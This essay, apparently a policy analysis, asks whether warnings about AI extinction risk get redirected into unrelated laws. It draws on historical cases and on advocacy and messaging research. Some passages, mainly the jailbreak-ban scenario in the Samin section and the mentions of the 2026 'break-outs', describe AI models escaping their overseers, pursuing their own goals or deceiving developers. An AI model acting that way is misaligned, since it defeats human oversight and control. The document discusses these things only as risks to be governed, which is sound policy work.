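In an online discussion at Econlib (2014), a commenter objected that most crises had raised government spending only temporarily, and that only the Depression had changed the long-run trend. Higgs joined in to ask people to read what he had written. The objection may be right about budgets, but a legal power can last for decades and cost almost nothing, so it would not show up in spending figures.

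The ratchet is a claim only about how long powers last, whether or not they address the danger. A good safety agency might outlive the alarm that created it, which safety advocates would welcome, but an unrelated clause might last just as long. By then, few people would remember why Congress had accepted the clause.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to warn the government that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts (Franck, Szilard and Seaborg, 1945, *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*). The committee expected an arms race unless governments agreed on effective international control. After the war, many of the project's scientists also wanted civilians to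 run atomic energy in the United States. Those at the Oak Ridge site wanted to exchange research freely again, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex.

The army helped draft a different law, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which many scientists thought would leave the military in charge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, used the danger the scientists had described to argue for an arrangement they opposed, testifying that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

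About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby legislators and talk to the press. By the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced another, which would deny the military control and encourage scientists to share their findings. The American Physical Society credits the physicists' campaign with the change.

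Then, in February 1946, another alarm moved public opinion towards military control, when the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves may have leaked the story himself, although it could also have come from the FBI, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to find lessons for governing AI. Congress still passed McMahon's bill, but with heavy punishments for revealing nuclear secrets.

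Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but its work included developing and making nuclear weapons. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission kept custody of almost the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military held nearly all of it from Eisenhower's presidency onwards. So the scientists won civilian control, at least for a few years, but lost much of the openness they had asked for. Their victory did not slow the arms race, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

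Their programme addressed the arms race through international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee endorsed the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan largely written by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It held that inspections alone would not work, and proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries would run only harmless facilities such as power stations. The plan was technically flawed because Oppenheimer wrongly believed that producers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons.

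Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and removed the Soviet Union's power to veto it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe list others that made the plan harder for the Soviets to accept and better for business. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, before the Americans had given up much, and he returned mining and refining to private companies. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first. In December the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the final vote, which in effect vetoed the plan.

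Many of the officials who backed the plan were only weakly committed to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department. Others thought that negotiating would please the public and that they could blame Moscow if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both the administration and the Soviets were negotiating only for propaganda.

That was a kind of redirection, since officials were using public support for controlling the bomb to discredit a rival. It probably did not displace anything better, because Stalin was building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, so the original report would very likely have failed too. A much weaker descendant, the International Atomic Energy Agency, appeared eleven years later. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, traces it to the authority in Oppenheimer's plan, although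 the agency mainly regulates and oversees nuclear materials and does not own them.

The weapons programme predated the warnings of 1945, but it owed something to an earlier warning. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who later served on the Chicago committee, lobbied the American government to start work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. This is the closest historical match for the worry that warning a government about a technology can lead it to seek that technology. It isn't redirection, because the government did what Szilard asked, though he spent much of the rest of his life trying to limit the weapons that resulted.

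### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build things atom by atom. He traced the idea to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Such machines might make almost anything cheaply, including weapons. Drexler also warned that self-copying machines could spread out of control. He wanted governments to support research towards molecular manufacturing and prepare for its dangers.

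In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative worth $500 million. Strange Loop Canon's *A Progress Check* quotes his speech at the California Institute of Technology, in which he recalled Feynman's question of what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. But the initiative defined nanotechnology broadly enough to cover almost any work on very small structures, so chemists, materials scientists and electronics researchers could all apply for the money.

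Two of the officials who set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, Kalil and Clinton's science adviser Neal Lane, also had another aim. Their paper *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* argued for more spending on nanotechnology research "particularly as part of a larger effort" to reverse cuts in the physical sciences and engineering. That was a respectable goal, and a vision of building with atoms was far more likely to excite Congress than a complaint about physics budgets.

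The technology's dangers soon became an embarrassment. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, published an article in Wired about how people might abuse it. The following year Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, argued in Scientific American that Drexler's machines were impossible. According to the Foresight Institute, he did so because Joy's fears threatened the funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is his side's account of Smalley's motives. Smalley also had chemical objections that many scientists found convincing.

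In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended basic experiments to find out whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. An essay in The New Atlantis later reported that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research, or even to those experiments. Drexler complained in an open letter to the president that fashionable topics had diverted resources into short-term work, though he called that work "well worth doing".

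Researchers in other fields clearly gained from the excitement Drexler had helped to create, though more from his promise than from his warning, which the initiative's supporters wished nobody had mentioned. It is also unclear whether anyone became less safe. Ignoring self-copying machines may have postponed the danger if they are possible and dangerous, and there was no danger to neglect if they are impossible. The main loss was the cheap experiments that might have shown whether such machines are possible and dangerous.

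### The USA PATRIOT Act

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and officials warned that more could follow. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress for wider powers to tap telephones, track internet communications and detain suspects. By 2 October he had told CNN that he was disappointed with the pace of Congress. President George W. Bush signed the resulting law, the 342-page USA PATRIOT Act, on 26 October.

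James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, recognised much of what Ashcroft's department had sent him. "It was a wish list of a lot of things they always wanted," he told a Milwaukee newspaper, according to PBS NewsHour's *Ashcroft Urges Swift Passage of Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001). He had told Ashcroft that the administration would be lucky to get a bill on those terms, and his committee worked on a slightly narrower one. Sensenbrenner was a senior member of the president's party, so he had little reason to invent the complaint. The History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) reproduced a letter in which a law professor made a similar complaint. The professor recalled that observers at the time saw the bill as a collection of proposals that legislators had repeatedly rejected, and wrote that most House Democrats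 did not get a copy until shortly before the vote.

Section 213 of the Patriot Act is the clearest example. It lets investigators with a warrant search a home or office and tell the owner only later, which lawyers call a "sneak and peek" search. The government said it needed this power against terrorists, who might flee or destroy evidence if they knew about a search. Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* reports that in one year officials made more than 11,000 requests under the section, of which 51 concerned terrorism. Jaycox (2014), in *Only 1/2 of 1% of "Patriot" Act Secret Warrants Used against Terrorism*, put the terrorism share at about half of one percent. Most of the other requests were for drug cases.

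A count of warrants doesn't show how much each one mattered, and a single search might prevent an attack. Responding to the charge that the Justice Department was misusing the act, Gonzales (2005), Ashcroft's successor, told Congress that many provisions had simply updated the law for new technology, and that investigators used them against other serious crimes "as was intended by Congress". The department's *The USA PATRIOT Act* called the changes "modest, incremental". Before the attacks, the department had already wanted the power to search secretly, and it got that power six weeks after them. If the changes were modest, it could have openly asked Congress to vote on secret searches in drug cases as a measure against drugs.

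Section 213 therefore looks like redirection, but the act as a whole does not. Other provisions made it easier for criminal investigators and intelligence agencies to share information, which is directly relevant to stopping an attack. There is also little sign that the secret searches displaced a better defence against terrorism. They did, however, reduce the privacy of people who had nothing to do with terrorism.

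Later events fit Higgs's ratchet fairly well. Congress set sixteen provisions of the act to expire at the end of 2005, but the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2005) lists section 213 as exempt. Justice at Stake, a campaign to protect the courts, complained that Congress renewed the act in 2006 largely as drafted. The renewal did at least require the courts to report to Congress each year on the delayed-notice warrants that section 213 allows, which is how we know about the 51. In 2009 a new administration, led by the other party, asked Congress to renew three expiring powers, though The Washington Times (2009) reported that it was open to more privacy protections. Those three powers lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

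### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and thousands of other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes cancer. Because the warning identified CFCs as the source of the damage, the remedy was to make less of them.

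Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, before anyone had proved the harm. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had not yet shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. British scientists had reported a seasonal "ozone hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but it did not fit the models, and most researchers treated it as an anomaly. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he was praising his own work, but he chose to include a detail that makes the case for the treaty look weaker.

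The treaty covered eight chemicals and set a timetable for cutting them. It also set up expert panels to review the evidence so that governments could tighten the limits. Governments soon had reason to do so, because in March 1988 an international panel established that ozone had thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew to more than 90. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances.

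Companies tried to influence this law too, and some profited from it. European producers fought controls, and Benedick recalled that his team came across an official European negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. American companies had also resisted, but in September 1986 a coalition of about 500 producers and users accepted international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, had identified a substitute ten years earlier and patented a way of making it in 1980, Dialogue Earth reports. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the policy scholar Adil Najam argues that the market leaders were losing ground to producers in countries such as Mexico, India and China, and knew that a ban would hurt these competitors more because the leaders could switch sooner.

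DuPont was thus a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, though a reluctant one. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes DuPont's chairman telling the Senate that the evidence did not call for "dramatic" cuts. The company later spent $500 million developing substitutes, by its own account in MIT Technology Review. The treaty was still not a case of redirection, because the rule that helped DuPont also removed the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

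*Global environmental politics*, a paper on the lessons of Montreal, describes the view that commercial interests and domestic politics delayed the treaty long enough to cause serious, avoidable damage. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's discovery and the signing. Some of the substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to reduce them.

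### Why Montreal turned out differently

| Case | Measurable hazard | Specific remedy | Substitute | Experts at the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, after Hiroshima | Yes, though partly unworkable | None for a government that wanted the bomb | Scientists at first, but not for Baruch's changes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No, a broad research programme | Other research, which got the money | Officials and scientists with other priorities |
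| PATRIOT Act | The attacks were plain, the future risk was not | No, a long list of police powers | Not applicable | Justice Department lawyers with old proposals |
| Montreal Protocol | Chlorine could be measured; ozone loss was confirmed after signing | Yes, cuts to eight chemicals | In development | Atmospheric scientists throughout |

A visible, measurable hazard doesn't seem to be enough to prevent redirection. The danger was obvious after Hiroshima and the attacks of 2001, and this may have made redirection easier by putting legislators in a hurry. Measurement helped more after the Montreal Protocol than before it. Scientists could report that the air held three parts per billion of chlorine and that the Antarctic ozone would not recover until this fell to two, and governments could set new limits accordingly.

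Having a specific remedy probably mattered more. It is hard to add an unrelated project to a timetable for eight chemicals, whereas almost any police power could plausibly help against terrorism and almost any laboratory could claim to work at a very small scale. But sponsors can still change a specific plan, as Oppenheimer found when Truman handed his to Baruch.

Substitutes for CFCs help explain why companies stopped fighting the treaty. Refrigerator makers wanted something that kept food cold and did not care whether it was a CFC. The American and Soviet governments, by contrast, had no substitute for the atomic bomb.

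Experts were involved in every one of these measures. Atmospheric scientists advised the negotiators throughout the ozone talks and wanted the same thing as the treaty's supporters. The Justice Department's lawyers had a list of changes they wanted ready because they knew a great deal about search warrants. So the experts' goals matter more than whether experts are involved.

These explanations are guesses from very little evidence. With four cases and four features, several accounts would fit equally well. The cases also can't show how often an alarm leads to redirection, because they are famous and were chosen for their contrasts. Other cases could leave a different impression. For instance, one alarm shifted a senator's existing project towards addressing the danger. Estes Kefauver began his campaign for a drug law largely because of high prices. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe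 birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress passed his bill in 1962 without most of the price controls and with stronger rules on safety and effectiveness.

The comparisons with AI are also imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead in AI. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test much more easily than a dangerous AI project. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. They also thought governments might try to control future technologies before those technologies had done anything as shocking as Hiroshima. The break-outs of 2026 killed nobody, though they alarmed many people.

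The Montreal Protocol is a hard example to follow for AI because the danger of CFCs came from their slow drift into the stratosphere, which was not why people bought them. Customers buy advanced AI for its ability to solve problems and act without much help, and that ability also makes loss of control dangerous. The equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitute would be a way to build very capable models that people can reliably control, and no company has one yet.

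## Whether to state the extinction risk openly

Advocates who want a law to prevent loss of control of AI can tell legislators that advanced AI might kill everyone, or they can ask for rules on something more familiar, such as bioterrorism or unreliable chatbots, and hope that those rules also help with the danger they fear most. The choice affects the chance of redirection, because a legislator who has never heard about the main danger is unlikely to write a law that addresses it.

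### Samin's argument

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued for stating the extinction risk openly in a 2023 essay, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. Other advocates were proposing rules without mentioning extinction, some to slow AI down, some to create a legal framework they could extend later, and some to get to know policymakers. Samin thought many of these efforts did more harm than good.

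Samin starts from the aim of preventing a catastrophe. Slowing AI down might help, but it isn't the same as preventing one. A rule written for another problem stops constraining a company once it has solved that problem. Samin writes that if the rule still lets companies train dangerous models, it only makes everyone die a bit later.

He then argues that advocates could not easily repair such a rule. They would have to get a second hearing from the same policymakers, perhaps at a stage when no one wanted their advice, and convince them that there was another, much larger danger. Everyone whose agreement the first law had needed would also have to accept the change, and by then many of them would firmly believe in the law's original purpose.

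The advocates would also have to explain why they had kept quiet. Samin imagines a newspaper reporting that "Luddites" had infiltrated politics because they feared the Terminator. He thinks a plan is bad if it fails once the people it depends on read about it.

Stating the risk openly might also work better. Samin guesses that governments have rarely benefited from holding back a technology, so they would need a reason to restrict AI that did not apply to earlier civilian technologies. The possibility of extinction is such a reason, unlike faulty chatbots. It also gives busy politicians a reason to put AI ahead of other problems. Samin therefore thinks that explaining the danger might matter more than proposing a particular rule, because people who understood the danger could find experts to draft one.

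To a lesser degree, Samin also worried that talk of a powerful technology might tempt governments to race for it, and that advocates may get it wrong when they describe dangers from outside their field. One campaign group had claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. Samin thought a security expert would dismiss this, because defenders could also use AI to find and fix bugs, and criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. The group changed its page after he spoke to them.

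### Lock-in

Samin's main example concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Suppose advocates persuade a government that jailbreaks are the problem, and it bans public access to any model that people can jailbreak. Development seems to slow down, but then OpenAI spends $2 billion on making its next model resistant, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies now comply with the law, so they keep training more capable models until one escapes its overseers and pursues its own goals.

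The advocates could ask for a stricter law before that happens, but legislators had agreed to wait for the economic benefits of AI only until companies fixed jailbreaks. Now the advocates want them to wait longer for a completely different reason, and the companies, which have done what was asked of them, will oppose the change. This difficulty of changing a law to serve a new purpose after it has passed is called lock-in.

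The example is plausible, but a law can take on a new purpose. Governments wrote the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and in 2016 they amended it to cut the use of some CFC substitutes because they were powerful greenhouse gases. But the treaty already had expert panels and a way to tighten its limits, which a simple ban on jailbreakable models might lack.

Lock-in is probably a bigger problem for narrow bans than for institutions. A body that tests models for one danger already has the staff and access to notice another. For example, the British AI Security Institute's tests of hacking abilities led it to study why some models had attacked real people. A ban on jailbreakable models would not have led to that research.

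Samin later changed his mind about some of this. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote that it might be fine to raise other risks to get a meeting, and then discuss extinction as well. He had also learned that a draft bill is often a better way to start the conversation. People in Washington told him that some of the failures he had predicted had already happened, though he did not describe them. According to a further note on the essay, neither the essay nor his later comment fully represents his current views.

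### The case for imperfect rules

One commenter on Samin's essay argued that even flawed rules would get governments used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight, so regulators would not be starting from nothing if something went badly wrong. Another thought that simple early policies could serve as experiments whose results would help legislators write more complex ones. This commenter also doubted that anyone could pass a law only about extinction while voters were worried about deepfakes, because that would take a great deal of political capital.

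A third commenter thought most advocates already followed a sensible middle course by talking mainly about near-term policies and mentioning extinction as much as they judged politically useful, while gaining experience and contacts. This commenter also thought the fear of exposure was unrealistic, because people in politics constantly say things for reasons other than believing them.

That last reply is weak. Politicians may forgive each other for such behaviour, but an advocate without votes or money has little to offer except reliable information. The reply about oversight is better, but it depends on the early rules giving a regulator power or knowledge it could use against the larger danger. A duty to report incidents would do this, unlike a labelling rule for deepfakes.

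Samin answered that a few months' delay would make no difference, because researchers were not on course to solve alignment in that time. The disagreement therefore depended partly on how quickly the danger would arrive.

### How often redirection would have to happen

One commenter illustrated this disagreement with hypothetical numbers. In a slow takeoff, AI improves gradually enough for people to see warnings and respond. In a fast takeoff, it becomes overwhelmingly capable before they can. The commenter supposed an 80 percent chance of a slow takeoff. Strategy A, which here can stand for modest rules, has a 50 percent chance of working in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. Strategy B, which can stand for campaigning openly for a law against extinction, has a 5 percent chance in either. Overall, Strategy A has a 40 percent chance of success (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 5 percent for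 B.

The commenter did not include redirection. To add it, let *r* be the share of A's successes that turn out to be laws about something else, which do nothing about the danger. A's chance of success then falls to 0.4(1 − *r*), which equals B's 5 percent when *r* is 87.5 percent. The open campaign would therefore be the better choice only if more than seven in eight of A's successes were redirected.

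The result depends heavily on the chance of a slow takeoff. If that chance is 20 percent, strategy A succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the two strategies are equally likely to succeed if redirection spoils half of A's successes. At 10 percent, A has no advantage even without redirection.

The commenter made up these numbers to illustrate a point, and the model leaves out a good deal. It counts success as all or nothing, although a law might reduce the danger a little. It counts a redirected law as harmless, although lock-in would make a later safety law harder to pass. It also omits the redirection of open campaigns, which clearly can happen. In September 2026 the warnings in the news were about losing control of AI, and Ted Cruz still described the Senate's bill as a response to biological and nuclear threats. If redirection spoiled the same share of both strategies' successes,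 it would not affect the comparison between them.

Advocates can also pursue more than one strategy. The same commenter wanted them to put extinction "on the table right away" and expected the warning to matter most after a frightening event.

The most doubtful number is the 5 percent. If an open campaign had a 20 percent chance of success instead, redirection would need to spoil only half of A's successes in the commenter's original case. Lock-in would also do more harm, because the advocates would lose a better opportunity. So it matters a lot how legislators respond when someone tells them plainly that AI could kill everyone.

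### ControlAI's briefings

The advocacy group ControlAI has tried this more systematically than anyone else. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the group's meetings with British parliamentarians of several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

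ControlAI got many of the meetings by writing to people it did not know and following up persistently. Between 80 and 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes." Few parliamentarians had staff with time to study AI.

The briefers spoke openly about extinction, but they began with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its signatories rather than a bare claim of their own. García Martínez found that telling a legislator "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?", and that a stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer it. The briefers explained who Hinton and Bengio were and pointed out the heads of the major AI companies. They then explained how developers train AI models and why they might lose control of one. They compared AI with bridges, medicines and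 aircraft, whose makers have to show that these products are safe before the public uses them.

At the end they asked specifically for public support for ControlAI's campaign, and one in three agreed. People had told the group at the outset that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded.

This is good evidence that a plain warning does not automatically end a conversation with a politician. It is weaker evidence that openness works better than the alternatives, because ControlAI, unlike Schiff and Schiff in their experiment with American state legislators, did not give a milder briefing to a comparison group. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

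The supporters also agreed to less than ControlAI wants. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. In a discussion of the briefings on LessWrong (2025), García Martínez set out a much stricter programme, most of which a parliamentarian could oppose even after signing the statement. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Large cloud computing companies would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A regulator could ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

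The campaign grew quickly. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment that relied partly on the group's own data, counted 125 British supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, which means about 7 percent of the 650 MPs were supporters.

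ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group's first campaign was meant to raise awareness, and that later conversations turned to prohibiting superintelligence. ControlAI drafted a bill to do this, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without the government's backing, very rarely becomes law because Parliament gives such bills so little time.

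In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The two lists of supporters may not overlap completely, but the more specific demand for a ban still attracted about three quarters as many people in Westminster as the much milder statement had.

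But nearly two years of briefings had not produced a law. In December 2025 ministers still insisted that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. At the end of November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, as PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported. He was now using the campaigners' language, perhaps partly because of ControlAI's meeting with the prime minister's office, but probably more because of the events of that summer.

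The campaign has also begun to stress national security. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leading that effort with ControlAI. This may help with ministers who pay more attention to security than to philosophy. It also brings back the risk that officials will mistake a warning about a technology for a warning about a rival, even when the advocates have been completely honest.

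### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the extinction risk openly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain why in an online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, where they call the strategy of talking about something else "too clever by half".

They give four reasons. Hiding one's real concern is dishonest, and listeners often sense it, because arguments tend to sound slightly wrong when the speaker thinks the issue is secondary. It is also probably unnecessary. Soares recalls dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorists, only for an elected official to reply that he was more afraid that somebody might build self-improving AI within three years and that it might wipe out humanity. The remedies also differ, so a law on deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building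 superintelligence. Finally, there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

The third reason, which is close to Samin's, is the most persuasive. The dinner story proves little, because officials who agree to dine with Soares are not typical. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that years of talking about bioterrorism have produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. That is true, but open warnings have not produced any such measure so far either.

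One endorsement of the book suggests that a listener can reject the extinction claim and still act on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but supported "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes". An advocate who had talked only about terrorists would not have learned that a sceptic would support such steps.

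In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about Soares's book, to measure the effect of hearing the argument in full. Views shifted most among those who knew least about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend, Soares was studying the effect of his own book, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how lawmakers would respond.

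### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics object that open warnings are too effective, because a politician who is thinking about the end of the world will neglect the people whom AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a similar criticism of the Senate's forums that year. She was disappointed that they emphasised audits, which would leave poorly funded outsiders to police enormous companies, when cities had already shown that they could ban facial recognition. A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

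Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

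Everyone then rated several outcomes on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of extinction headlines, compared with no headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
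| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The labels in the table account for the large number of tests, since checking many outcomes will produce a few apparent effects by chance. Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Two of the other effects on present harms were modest increases that also shrank when the researchers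 repeated the test.

Throughout the experiments, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. So extinction stories do not seem to distract people from present harms, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines.

A legislature can still be distracted when its voters are not. Congress has limited time for debate, and a committee that spends a month on frontier models has less time for biased lending software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about agendas, funding or the attention of regulators.

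British politics offers one small counterexample. In mid-September 2026, when fears of extinction were being widely reported, Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law to protect people's rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). This was not redirection, since the committee's inquiry must have begun well before the alarm. But the alarm did not stop the committee from pressing its case, and may have drawn attention to it.

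Safety advocates have more reason to worry that present harms will distract from extinction risk than the reverse. If most voters care more about present harms, a politician who gets their attention with an extinction warning will be tempted to offer them a law about something else.

### What moves the public

Experiments on messages mostly suggest that warning of extinction is a poor way to get ordinary people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

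Jobs was the highest-scoring theme and children also scored well, while existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and may cling harder to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. Finally, they find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. The researchers considered a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They answered that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, the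 break-outs of summer 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was when the researchers ran their test.

The method is also limited because it forces people to rank messages against each other, so a message can come last even if it persuades many people. The focus groups showed that people who care deeply about jobs rarely see the issue as a reason for political action, because they feel responsible for retraining themselves.

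An experiment in Britain in early 2026 reached a similar result by a better method. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had proposed the experiment in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The experiment randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. But reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may need to understand how a disaster could happen before they take it seriously.

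That would help explain why ControlAI did so much better with parliamentarians. Its briefings lasted about 45 minutes, long enough to explain how developers train a model and why it might deceive them, whereas a campaign message is only one sentence long. Extinction may therefore be reasonable to discuss when meeting a legislator, but a bad choice for a petition slogan.

Urgency can also reduce a warning's effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people read forecasts that AI would transform work by various dates. Only a forecast for 2060 significantly increased their worry about losing jobs, perhaps because earlier dates seemed less believable. If people treat extinction the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares's insistence that time is short may persuade fewer people than a more distant date would, though they could hardly give a later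 date than the one they believe.

None of these experiments shows which law people would accept once they were alarmed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worries about jobs and children will create demand for broader measures to reduce the risks of AI, but a message may raise support only for rules on its own subject. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and co-authors found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. People worried about electricity use would presumably be satisfied with rules that address it. Across several countries, people who see AI as riskier also prefer stronger safety rules, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but this correlation doesn't show what a particular warning would do.

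Researchers could test directly for redirection by showing each person a message about jobs, children or extinction, then asking them to choose between a bill that protects workers and one that requires developers to test their models for deception. If most of the people who read about jobs chose the worker-protection bill, a campaign about jobs would probably lead to a law that protects workers.

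### Partisan division

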